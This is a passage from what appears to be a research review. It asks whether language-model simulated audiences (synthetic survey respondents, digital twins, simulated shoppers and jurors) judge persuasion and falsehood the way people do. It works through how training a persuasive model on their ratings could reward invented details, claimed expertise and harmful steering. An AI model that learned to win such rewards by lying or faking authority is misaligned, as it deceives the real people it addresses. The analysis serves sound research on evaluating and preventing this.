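| D, with an invented detail | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average | 3.35 | 3.35 |

The overall averages are identical, and the correlation across the four pitches is 0.99. Individual ratings can also match closely. If every simulated respondent copies a real person's ratings of A and B exactly, while one in five rates C a point too low and one in five rates D a point too high, 90% of all ratings are identical. But people prefer C and the panel prefers D, so training that compares the two and keeps the panel's favorite would teach the sender to invent the detail.

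Something similar happened when Maier and colleagues removed the demographics from Gemini's prompt. The average rating across all surveys was 4.0, the same as for people, and the spread of ratings was closer to the human one than in any of the main experiments. But correlation attainment was only 50%, compared with 92% with demographics, so the simulated shoppers had become much worse at telling the products apart.

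A panel can also have the wrong averages and still be useful for training. If it rates every pitch half a point too high, the error cancels out when two pitches compete. The harmful errors are those that favour one pitch over the other. In El and Zou's training, both pitches came from the same sender, so the real difference in appeal was probably small in many contests, and even a slight bias could decide the winner. Most of the general evidence concerns different products, questions or experiments, so it is little help in judging such close contests.

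### Polls, groups and missing dissent

Simulated respondents have larger problems with opinion polls. Smith and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic surveys with high-quality public opinion polls in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report. The digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

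Near-unanimity is a particular concern for deception. If a quarter of real shoppers would notice a false claim, a realistic audience of 20 should include about five who notice it. When simulated shoppers nearly all answer alike, the audience may include none, and by the break-even rule a lie that would lose points among real shoppers can then gain them. The whole simulated audience could also catch a lie that most people would miss.

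In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns increased a simulated sample from 500 respondents to 5,000, and the average error fell only from 6.8 percentage points to 6.7. A larger sample averages out random variation, but not errors that all the simulated respondents share. The researchers' system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They work with Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in showing that human respondents are still necessary. Their results nonetheless suggest that accuracy on familiar questions is a poor guide to how well a simulated audience will predict people's reactions to an untested pitch.

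Simulated answers can also be close to the public's overall but far off for subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four points of the public's answers to common political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found that the models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and compressed them on others. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. A simulated audience with varied demographic personas may therefore fail to reproduce how real groups disagree. Because the direction of the error depends on the topic, no single correction, such as shrinking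 every group difference by a third, would work for all topics.

### Samples that agree with themselves

A simulated audience can give stable results that are wrong. *Consistently Wrong* summarises a survey about plant-based meat alternatives that Jahn, Klinke and colleagues (2026) ran in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples through Prolific and generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen, for a total of 11,648 observations of 123 variables.

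The synthetic respondents were created in three ways. When one prompt produced a whole batch, the average pass rate for consistency between waves was 0.59. Creating the respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first wrote a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, raised it to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for people. But average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it far less than they improved consistency.

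El and Zou trained each sender three times, which helps to distinguish a real preference of the simulated audience from chance. Repeating the training cannot show that people share the preference, because the same simulated audience would make the same mistake in every run.

### Digital twins and their originals

Digital twins allow a stricter, person-by-person test. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared answers from Gemini and GPT-5-mini with those of matched individuals and with the average answer expected from people with the same profile. The human answers correlated with this expected answer at 0.436. The correlation was higher for the synthetic answers, at 0.586 for Gemini and 0.549 for GPT-5-mini, so the simulated respondents were more typical of their profiles than the real people were. The synthetic answers correlated with those of the matched individuals at only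 0.279 for Gemini and 0.259 for GPT-5-mini.

Most of that modest match seems to come from the profile. If a person's answers and their twin's were related only through the same expected answer, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with that answer. That product is about 0.26 for Gemini (0.436 × 0.586) and about 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The observed correlations are barely higher, which suggests that the twins captured very little that was distinctive about the people they simulated.

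Twins can also match people's average scores but vary less than people do. One study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with the people they were modeled on, using creative tasks. On one task, the average scores were almost identical, at 1.012 for twins and 1.013 for people, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, was 0.010 for twins and 0.014 for people. On another measure, the standard deviation was 0.018 for twins and 0.050 for people.

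A simulated audience can be used to train a sender if, as a whole, it prefers the same pitches as real shoppers, even if it doesn't predict each shopper accurately. Better individual predictions can even make an audience less realistic, because the safest guess for each person is usually a typical answer, and an audience built from such guesses leaves out unusual readers, such as those who check a date or distrust a confession. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) used Eurobarometer, a large survey of European countries, to compare simulated respondents with conventional statistical models trained on survey answers. The statistical models predicted individuals better but produced far too little variety overall, while some of the simulated samples preserved more of it.

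### New wording

All of these comparisons use a fixed set of questions or messages, while a sender in training keeps producing new ones. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then resembled human ratings significantly less, although the size of the drop varied between models. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to check how similar simulated answers are to human ones in each experiment.

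Checking a simulated audience against people once, before training a sender on its ratings, may not be enough. As training changes the sender's writing, its pitches may become unlike the texts used in that check. Training also favours the pitches that the audience rates highest, including any that it overrates. An audience that ranked ordinary advertisements correctly could therefore become less reliable as training proceeds. A check would need to include the sender's latest pitches, with honest and false versions of the same text.

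## Are simulated people easier to persuade than real people?

Simulated people often change their answers more readily than real people do, but some models change theirs less readily, and the results depend heavily on how the experiment is set up. "Easier to persuade" can mean that a simulated person changes its mind more often, shifts its opinion further when it does, or is persuaded by messages that don't persuade real people. Studies comparing models with people have measured different things, which explains part of their disagreement.

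### A conversation about plastic

*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) found the largest gap between real and simulated people. The researchers tried to persuade American adults and models to adopt greener habits. They simulated each adult with a persona built from that person's data, and used a program to generate the ages, careers, hobbies and climate views of a third, synthetic group. The analysis covered 1,129 people, 1,129 simulated participants and 1,200 synthetic ones, although the abstract mentions three groups of 1,200 and a total of 3,200.

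Everyone answered the same questionnaire twice. In between, they either read a fixed statement about climate change and plastic or chatted with a language model for up to five rounds. The table shows the average changes Doudkin and colleagues report, with each scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Outcome | People | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act more sustainably | +0.007 | +0.107 | +0.187 |
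| Support for climate policy | +0.014 | +0.050 | +0.101 |
| Sustainable consumption | +0.017 | +0.139 | +0.246 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.001 | −0.209 | −0.166 |

Intentions rose by less than 1% of the scale among people and by almost 19% in the synthetic group. When Doudkin and colleagues analysed the people separately, they found only two statistically significant effects of the chats. Both were small, and with so many outcomes, either could be due to chance.

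The last row of the table suggests that some of the simulated change was not persuasion. A short chat cannot alter how much plastic someone has already used, and real people's answers stayed the same, but the simulated participants changed theirs by about a fifth of the scale. Doudkin and colleagues suspect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model that has just read an argument against plastic may write what a persuaded person would write, including that they used less plastic in the past.

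All the messages also argued for the same side, so the experiment can't show whether simulated participants are persuaded by any argument or only by arguments for conclusions the underlying model already favours. Testing this would also require messages that argue against climate policy or in favour of plastic.

Doudkin and colleagues also used simulation to choose their messages. They tested seven persuasion strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that worked best, such as asking participants to imagine their future selves. Those four then had almost no effect on real people. The three rejected strategies might have done no better, but this is a small example of how messages selected using a simulated audience can fail with a real one.

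### One simulated counterpart for each person

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, found a much smaller difference between how far people's and models' ratings moved overall. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, and rated the statement again. Some sets of comments leaned towards the statement, some against it, and some were more neutral. Six models then simulated each person's second rating, given the same comments, the person's demographics and personality scores, and their actual first rating.

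Five of the six models showed no consistent error in either direction. The sixth, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, was off by only 0.12 points on average. Errors for individuals were much larger, averaging 0.64 to 0.90 points depending on the model, but they largely cancelled out.

The models' pattern of change was less realistic. People usually kept their original rating, but when they changed it, the change was sometimes large. The models changed their ratings more often but in smaller steps, mostly by a single point. They also chose the neutral midpoint too often and strong agreement or disagreement too rarely. Whether the simulated people were easier to persuade therefore depends on whether persuasion is measured by how often ratings changed or by how much. Pohl and colleagues suggest that a prompt that mentions the option of updating may encourage a model to update, but they did not test this.

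Many small shifts can give a sender in training a different incentive from a few large ones. Suppose a message shifts two in ten real readers by two points each, but four in ten simulated readers by one point each. The average shift is the same, but a reward that counts how many readers moved would be twice as high with the simulated audience.

### Why ranking matters most for training

Participants also ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the models predicted each person's ranking. Pohl and colleagues scored each prediction with Kendall's rank correlation,

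τ = (*N*_c − *N*_d) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of pairs of comments (three), *N*_c is the number that the model and the person put in the same order, and *N*_d is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and guessing scores 0 on average. The six models averaged between −0.036 and 0.020. In other words, they put between 48% and 51% of pairs in the same order as the person did, no better than tossing a coin.

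This failure matters more for training than any exaggeration of how far people move. Suppose that a message *m* shifts people's beliefs by Δ(*m*), and shifts simulated people by

*a* + *b*Δ(*m*), with *b* > 0.

If *b* is 15, the simulated audience is far too easy to persuade, but the message that moves people most still moves the simulated audience most. El and Zou's training would keep the same winners as with real people, and Wei and colleagues' would reinforce the same attempts, because both compare messages with one another. The exaggeration would inflate evaluation scores, but the sender wouldn't learn to prefer the wrong messages. If an audience instead moved by a realistic amount but ranked messages at random, it would look accurate on average, but the sender couldn't learn from it which messages persuade people.

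To reward deception more than people do, a simulated audience needs a further error. Let *F*(*m*) be 1 if the message contains a false claim and 0 if it does not, and let the simulated shift be

*a* + *b*Δ(*m*) + *dF*(*m*).

Δ(*m*) already includes real people's reaction to the false claim, so *d* is the extra credit that only the simulated audience gives it. If *d* is positive, the simulated audience will favor some lies that real people would not.

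There are two reasons for caution about the near-zero correlations. People disagreed about which comments were convincing, so even a perfect picture of the population would have predicted individual rankings poorly, and finding a comment convincing is not quite the same as changing one's mind. But each model consistently ranked the same comments highly across all the personas, while people's average ranks for the 27 comments were bunched near the middle. An audience of 20 simulated readers could therefore vote almost unanimously for a message on which 20 people would split evenly. Training would then push the sender strongly towards whatever kind of message the model happened to rank highly.

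Other comparisons have found better agreement on which treatments work. Hewitt and colleagues' predictions followed the real effects closely. The review *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes another set of replications with a lower correlation of roughly 0.5, in which the models also overestimated human effects. In the formula, those models had a *b* above 1 and kept at least some of the order. However, whole experiments differ from one another far more than three comments on the same topic do, and a sender's competing drafts are more like the comments.

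### Predicting a person is not the same as playing one

Researchers can also ask a model to predict how far someone else's belief will move. To test this, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) collected the 1,035 conversations of the PUPPET dataset in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether mental health apps help, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as steering the user towards paid products, or prosocial, such as supporting the user's wellbeing. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that paid mental health tools are generally more effective than free practices.

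These participants' ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction, although the median change was close to zero. That fits the human pattern in Pohl and colleagues' experiment, where many people kept their views and a few changed them a lot. The shift in ratings also qualifies Doudkin and colleagues' result, since the people in their study may have been hard to persuade partly because they already had settled views on climate change. People can also be persuaded of falsehoods. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models convinced people of conspiracy theories.

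Four models then read each conversation, along with the person's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. On average, GPT-4o underestimated the change by 1.3 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash overestimated it by 2.1 points, Llama-3.1-70B overestimated it by 2.8 points, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost exactly right. Giving the models the participants' demographics and personality scores shifted these averages slightly but did not reliably improve the predictions.

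None of these biases is large on a 100-point scale, but the models made large errors when predicting how much individuals would change. The typical error (the root mean square) was between 20 and 22 points, and the standard deviation of the actual changes was about 22, so the models did little better than guessing the average change for everyone.

One result comes close to measuring *d*. Llama was less accurate when the hidden incentive was harmful than when it was prosocial, because it overestimated how far people would move. A sender trained on Llama's predictions would therefore be over-rewarded for harmful steering in particular. However, the other three models' accuracy did not differ significantly between the experimental conditions, and harmful steering need not involve false claims.

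Shen and colleagues also tested four existing methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language, which produced nine scores in total. Eight had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The methods may still be good at spotting manipulative tactics, but those tactics don't always work, so the number of manipulative passages in a trained sender's messages is poor evidence of how many people the messages would persuade.

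All of these models were predicting a person's response. Models played the shoppers in El and Zou's study and the jurors in Wei and colleagues' study, and playing a role can give very different results from predicting. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* compared the two directly. It used posts from the same Reddit forum, where people publish an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark replies that changed their view. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful ones to the same posts. Eight models then judged each reply twice, once in the role of the original poster and once as an observer predicting the poster's reaction.

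Every model accepted more replies as the poster than as the observer. The gap was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose error rates imply that it accepted about 80% of all replies as the poster and 20% as the observer, when half had actually succeeded. The researchers suggest that the model playing the poster treats the reply as if a user had addressed it directly, which triggers sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users. The observer's low acceptance rate may be partly reasonable, because most replies on a real forum probably fail and the models weren't told that half of these had succeeded.

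Even when playing the poster, some models accepted too few replies. GLM-4.7 accepted only about a third. GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's audiences, also rejected too many, and its verdicts matched people's about 54% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. The highest was about 59%, for GPT-5.5. El and Zou's simulated shoppers were therefore probably not especially easy to persuade compared with other language models, but they may have been poor judges of what persuades people.

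A general readiness to agree does not favour either of two competing pitches, but features that sway models more than people can. In the same study, people were more likely to change their minds when a reply used vocabulary that was not in their own post, while the models were more likely to be persuaded by replies that stayed close to it. Confident wording helped persuade people but had no clear effect on the models. Appeals to credibility, such as personal experience or expert authority, swayed the models more than people. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of people and 24% of simulated posters on average, although such replies made up 1% of the sample. The preference for credibility is the most relevant to deception because a sender can easily claim expertise it does not have. These replies cannot be used to determine whether models give more credit than people do to *invented* expertise.

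Using a different model might not help much. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people, so an audience drawn from several models could still share mistaken preferences.

### Following the neighbours

People also change their beliefs because of what others think, and in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), simulated people changed theirs more readily than the real people did. The study had 12 open models simulate 341 participants from an earlier experiment on immigration, oil and fuel. In each of three rounds, participants rated a statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw how several others had rated it and why, and could then revise their rating. The simulated participants saw the same answers from others as the real ones had.

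The models changed their ratings more than people did. Proma and colleagues measured conformity by correlating the change in each participant's rating with the gap between their first rating and their neighbours' average. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, ranging from 0.34 to 0.55, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. The remaining model, Qwen3-4B, showed almost no conformity.

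Some of this may come from inaccurate first ratings, which the simulated participants had to generate from a persona containing demographics and personality scores. The people's first ratings averaged 2.25, compared with 1.45 for the models that reason before answering and 2.55 for the others. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models may have been better at recognising the false ones. A model that gives a low first rating to a false statement the real person half believed has to change its rating more to match neighbours who also half believe it.

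That would be an odd kind of gullibility, in which the simulated person starts out more accurate than the real one and then gives in to the group. The published averages cannot confirm this pattern because they combine moves towards false statements with moves towards true ones.

The prompt may also have encouraged the models to change their ratings. People could revise their rating or leave it alone, but the models had to rate the statement again and give a short rationale "explaining your update", which suggests that an update is expected.

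### Why the studies disagree

The results differ most clearly by whether the model was given the person's starting belief. Pohl and colleagues and Shen and colleagues supplied each person's real first rating, and the models' average errors were small. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the models produced their own starting beliefs and changed them too much. The same was probably true in Doudkin and colleagues' experiment, since the simulated participants' average intentions before the messages already differed from those of the people they were based on.

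In a single experiment, Pohl and colleagues withheld the real first ratings and had the models generate them from the personas. The final ratings of all six models then differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference. They also warn that over several rounds of discussion, a simulated person's beliefs may move away from any that a real person held, even if the first round started from real data. They call this simulation drift. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) proposes tracking the simulated person's beliefs in an explicit probabilistic model as a remedy.

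The simulated audiences used to train senders resemble the less accurate group because they lacked real people's starting beliefs. El and Zou's shoppers had a biography but no recorded opinion of the product, and Wei and colleagues assigned their jurors a starting probability of guilt.

How easily a simulated audience is persuaded also depends on the model, and larger models are not always harder to persuade. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct answers over four rounds of persuasion. They had no human comparison group, so their results show only how the models differ from each other. On average, GPT-4o-mini resisted about 72% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, less than 4%. But the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 resisted more often (49%) than the version ten times its size (33%).

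Topic also has a large effect. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini resisted persuasion 84% of the time on general factual questions but only 43% on medical ones. A simulated audience that rejects false claims about geography might therefore accept them about a health supplement. Telling GPT-4o-mini that it had a particular level of self-esteem lowered its resistance on the factual questions to about 65%, so a persona can change how persuadable a model is without making it resemble a real person.

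Even the wording of a question can affect models more than it affects people. Pohl and colleagues showed half of their participants a statement in favour of universal basic income and the other half a statement against it. After reading the comments, real participants' support for the policy fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 0.43 and 0.36 points. Support among participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash fell by 0.54 points with the favourable statement and hardly at all with the unfavourable one. Depending on the wording, the simulated participants therefore seemed either more or less persuadable than the real ones.

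### Is "more gullible" a fair summary?

Simulated people seem to change their minds more readily than real people, especially when a model plays the person instead of predicting what the person will do, and when it has to invent the person's starting belief. Doudkin and colleagues and Proma and colleagues both found this, and Pohl and colleagues found more frequent shifts even when the model was given real starting beliefs. But some models reject arguments that changed real people's minds, and some underestimate how much people will change their views, so calling simulated people more gullible is too broad.

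These experiments mostly did not test whether simulated people believe false claims. Doudkin and colleagues' messages promoted greener habits, and the Reddit comments argued about matters of opinion. Proma and colleagues used many false statements, but the pressure to believe them came from neighbours' ratings, not from a sender making things up. None of these studies isolated the effect of a false claim, so none can estimate *d*. Llama's overestimate of harmful steering is a hint that *d* may be positive for some models.

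Simulated people are often persuaded by different things than real people are, and this criticism is better supported than the claim that they are easier to persuade. A sender trained on simulated people would learn to stay close to the reader's vocabulary and to claim authority, whether or not that works on real people. If it also learned to lie, this would more likely be because false claims supply what the models overvalue than because the models agree too easily with everything.

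## Are simulated people more or less sceptical than real people?

Simulated people may be more sceptical than real people of falsehoods debunked in the model's training data, and more trusting of falsehoods the data doesn't cover. Language models are trained on many articles debunking the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, so a model may reject that claim even while playing someone who believes it. But the training data probably contains nothing about the material of one particular watch case, so the model has no reason to doubt a pitch that falsely calls it silicone.

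Both errors could have the same cause, which is that the model's own view leaks into the role. Suppose a real person believes a claim with strength *b*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model, answering for itself, would give the claim a probability of *p*. If the model's own view has weight *w*, the simulated person believes the claim with strength

*s* = (1 − *w*)*b* + *wp*.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *w* be 0.5. For a vaccine myth with *b* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.02, the simulated person's belief is 0.16, about half as strong as the real person's. For a plausible made-up claim about a watch case, with *b* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9, it is 0.75, which is stronger than the real person's. If the hypothesis is right, a sender trained on such an audience would learn to avoid famous myths and make up unfamiliar details. A developer who tested the audience with famous myths would find it hard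 to fool.

### How people judge true and false news

Real people are also sceptical of false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of false news that fact-checkers had debunked. If *T* is the average rating of the true news and *F* that of the false news, both from 0 to 1, then

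discernment = *T* − *F*

scepticism bias = (1 − *T*) − *F*.

Discernment, *T* − *F*, measures how well people tell true news from false news, where *T* and *F* are their average ratings of each. Scepticism bias, (1 − *T*) − *F*, is how far they fall short of fully accepting true news minus how far they fall short of fully rejecting false news. For example, average ratings of 0.6 for true news and 0.3 for false news give a discernment of 0.3 and a scepticism bias of 0.1.

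People were good at telling true news from false, with a discernment effect of 1.12 standard deviations that was positive in 298 of the 303 comparisons. They also had a small scepticism bias of 0.32 standard deviations, meaning they were more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. They were especially sceptical of news that clashed with their politics, but showed no clear sign of gullibility about news that matched their politics. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found a slight tendency to judge online news false.

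These experiments asked people to think about accuracy, which may make them more careful than when they are scrolling or shopping. Fact-checkers also tend to pick out striking falsehoods, and Pfänder and Altay note that false news is often more sensational than true news. Even so, a realistic simulated audience should reject most well-known false news, and would be too sceptical only if it rejected more than people do.

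### Myths that models have read about

Choi and colleagues' three surveys covered health in the United States in 2023, climate change in the United States in 2025 and pandemic politics in South Korea in 2020. The table gives their main results with the original version of the prompt for the simulated respondents.

| | Health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 486 | 377 | 708 |
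| People's average belief | 2.14 (scale of 1–7) | 50% agreed | 1.97 (scale of 1–4) |
| People's average willingness to share | 2.18 (scale of 1–7) | 23% would share | 1.27 (scale of 1–3) |
| Correlation of belief and sharing, people | 0.606 | 0.418 | 0.342 |
| Correlation of belief and sharing, simulated | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.749 |
| Variation in belief explained by profile, people | 6.9% | 10.2% | 22.8% |
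| Variation in belief explained by profile, simulated | 83.1% | 75.9% | 74.0% |

People believed some claims much more than others. Average belief was 1.33 out of 7 for the Bluetooth claim, but 3.75, close to the midpoint, for the claim that most generic sunscreens contain cancer-causing benzenes. In the climate survey, 59% agreed with a meme that called the Paris climate treaty useless for protecting the environment.

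Choi and colleagues compared the simulated answers with these using the earth mover's distance, the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With belief rescaled from 0 to 1, the distance for all the models combined was 0.10 for health, 0.11 for climate and 0.15 for pandemic politics. The difference between the simulated and human averages cannot be larger than this, so overall the models were not far more sceptical or more credulous than people. But the distance does not show the direction of the difference, and Choi and colleagues do not report whether each model believed too much or too little.

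The size of the distance suggests that one model's simulated respondents were more sceptical than real people. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a distance of 0.435 on the climate survey when it answered without reasoning first. People's average belief was 0.50, so a distance that large means that nearly all its simulated respondents accepted the claims or nearly all rejected them. On the health survey its distance was 0.18, about what it would be if every simulated respondent had called every claim completely inaccurate. Blanket rejection is therefore the more likely explanation for both distances. DeepSeek-V3 had a distance of only 0.056 on the same climate questions, so not all models give such extreme answers.

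Belief and sharing were linked much more strongly among the simulated respondents than among real people. Real people share some claims they don't believe, to amuse their friends or to show which side they are on. Choi and colleagues cite research in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. People also keep quiet about much of what they believe, as the climate survey shows. A sender rewarded for shares would learn from a simulated audience that it must be believed, whereas on a real platform an obvious but entertaining falsehood might get just as many shares.

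The simulated answers also followed the profiles too closely. Real people's demographics, attitudes, habits and acquaintances explained between 7% and 23% of the variation in their belief, compared with about three-quarters or more for simulated respondents. Part of this gap arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of 13 model set-ups before this calculation, which removes much of the random variation, while each real person answered only once. The averaging may also have strengthened the link between belief and sharing.

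Traits such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use had the most exaggerated effects. A simulated person who trusts science may therefore be more sceptical than their real counterpart, while one who distrusts it may be more credulous. These errors could cancel out in the average, but they would still matter when the sender can tell its readers apart, as the chat models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained could, because the credulous personas would reward falsehoods that their real counterparts doubt.

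The models made little use of information about people's acquaintances. When Choi and colleagues removed this information from their statistical analysis, its predictions became noticeably worse for real people's answers but hardly any worse for simulated ones. The models' written reasoning also rarely mentioned acquaintances. This may not conflict with Proma and colleagues' finding that simulated people follow their neighbours too readily, because the two studies gave the models different information. Proma and colleagues showed them what the neighbours thought of each statement, while Choi and colleagues' profiles described acquaintances without giving their opinions of the claims.

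One possible explanation for the exaggerated traits comes from *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), which suggests that models group the sources in their training text into truthful and untruthful ones, based on shared features such as style. When the researchers trained Alpaca, an early model, on true answers to one set of questions, its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training it on false answers instead lowered that share to 10%. If a persona resembles an untruthful source, a model might simulate it as accepting falsehoods on every topic, whereas a real person who distrusts vaccines may be well informed about sunscreen. The researchers did not test this with simulated survey respondents.

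### Do simulated people know too much?

Researchers noticed early on that simulated people can be too well informed. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) tested whether models could simulate groups of participants in four classic experiments. Recent models of the time reproduced the known findings in three, including Milgram's experiment on obedience. The fourth tested the wisdom of crowds, the tendency for the average of many people's guesses to be close to the truth even when individual guesses are far off. Some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, simulated participants whose answers were too accurate, which the paper calls hyper-accuracy distortion.

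Newer models may have a related problem. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports an evaluation in which even advanced models often failed to acknowledge that a person can hold a false belief. Such a model would be poor at simulating someone who believes a myth.

In *BELIEFSIM*, Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can predict who will believe what. They asked seven models whether particular Americans had judged a claim true or false. The judgements came from two datasets, MIST, in which 409 people judged the same 100 claims, and PANDORA, in which 318 people each judged three rumours about news events and natural disasters. The table shows how often the models were right, on average.

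| Information in the prompt | MIST | PANDORA |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 88.9% | 56.8% |
| The claim, the person's demographics and the typical beliefs of their demographic group | 90.9% | 65.6% |

The typical beliefs came from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, and covered topics such as religion and trust in science. Personas with demographics but without these beliefs led to worse predictions than using no persona. The figures in the second row are somewhat optimistic because Borah and colleagues chose the category of beliefs that worked best.

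On MIST, a model that knew nothing about the person did almost as well as one with a detailed persona. Pfänder and Altay's results make this less surprising, because if most people can tell true headlines from false ones, a model will usually match them just by judging whether the headline is true. With the rumours, the models did little better than chance until they had information about beliefs. That fits the idea that a simulated audience is more realistic when the model recognises the claim, but rumours may also divide people more, which would make their responses harder for any model to predict.

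Borah and colleagues also examined whether the models' own knowledge caused their errors. Confidence in the facts biased predictions made without a persona, but it was not the main reason for the remaining errors. Models that were better at judging whether claims were true were not always better at predicting people's verdicts. The model's own view probably has some influence on the role, but reducing *w* in the formula to zero would not make the simulated people realistic.

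### Lies that nothing in the text exposes

Most lies in a sales pitch are not famous myths, and a receiver who knows nothing relevant and cannot check the claim must decide how much to trust the sender. According to communication researcher Timothy Levine's 2014 truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) argues that most information is accurate enough that believing it usually does no harm, while constant suspicion would take effort and strain relationships.

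*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from other people as typical triggers of suspicion. The surveillance video in the historical trial that Wei and colleagues used would be one such inconsistency. An advertisement may itself be a trigger, since everyone knows the seller wants to make a sale.

When people try to detect lies, they are not much better than chance. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged statements in real time, without training or special tools. On average, they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, which means they called about 57% of statements true, although only half were. This tendency to call too many statements true is known as truth bias. Police officers and other experts are not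 significantly more accurate, although people who use structured methods, such as scoring how detailed a statement is, can reach about 70%.

A truth-biased judge becomes more accurate as lies become rarer. If a share *h* of statements is honest, the accuracy implied by Bond and DePaulo's figures is

0.61*h* + 0.47(1 − *h*).

This gives 54% accuracy when half the statements are honest and about 60% when nine in ten are. Most experiments use an even mix, which makes trusting people look like worse judges than they would be in everyday life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind.

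People have a truth bias towards other people but are sceptical about news. Pfänder and Altay suggest that this is because what people tell each other is usually true, while many people distrust journalists and social media. Simulated audiences therefore have no single level of human scepticism to match. Real shoppers reading an advertisement might be as trusting as people listening to a friend, or as wary as people reading headlines on Facebook.

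### Models as lie detectors

The first comparisons found that models were much more trusting than people. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and from early models, including GPT-4. People called 59% to 64% of statements true, depending on the prompt, while the models called 67% to 99% true. The models remained very trusting even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious or revealed how many of the statements were lies. When nobody asked GPT-4 whether a statement was honest, it did not raise the possibility of deception. This last result matters most for simulated shoppers, who are asked which product they would buy, not whether the seller is lying.

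*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found, across 4,800 judgments by eight models, that models that reason before answering were less truth-biased than the others but still more truth-biased than people. Several advanced models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truths and poor at recognising lies.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that models given a simple prompt tended to call texts truthful. The models included GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's audiences. Instructions to think step by step made some smaller models, especially Mistral-7B, call more texts deceptive, but two larger models stayed truth-biased whatever the prompt. The researchers suggest that models judge whether a text is factually plausible rather than what its writer intended. If so, a plausible invention would easily fool them.

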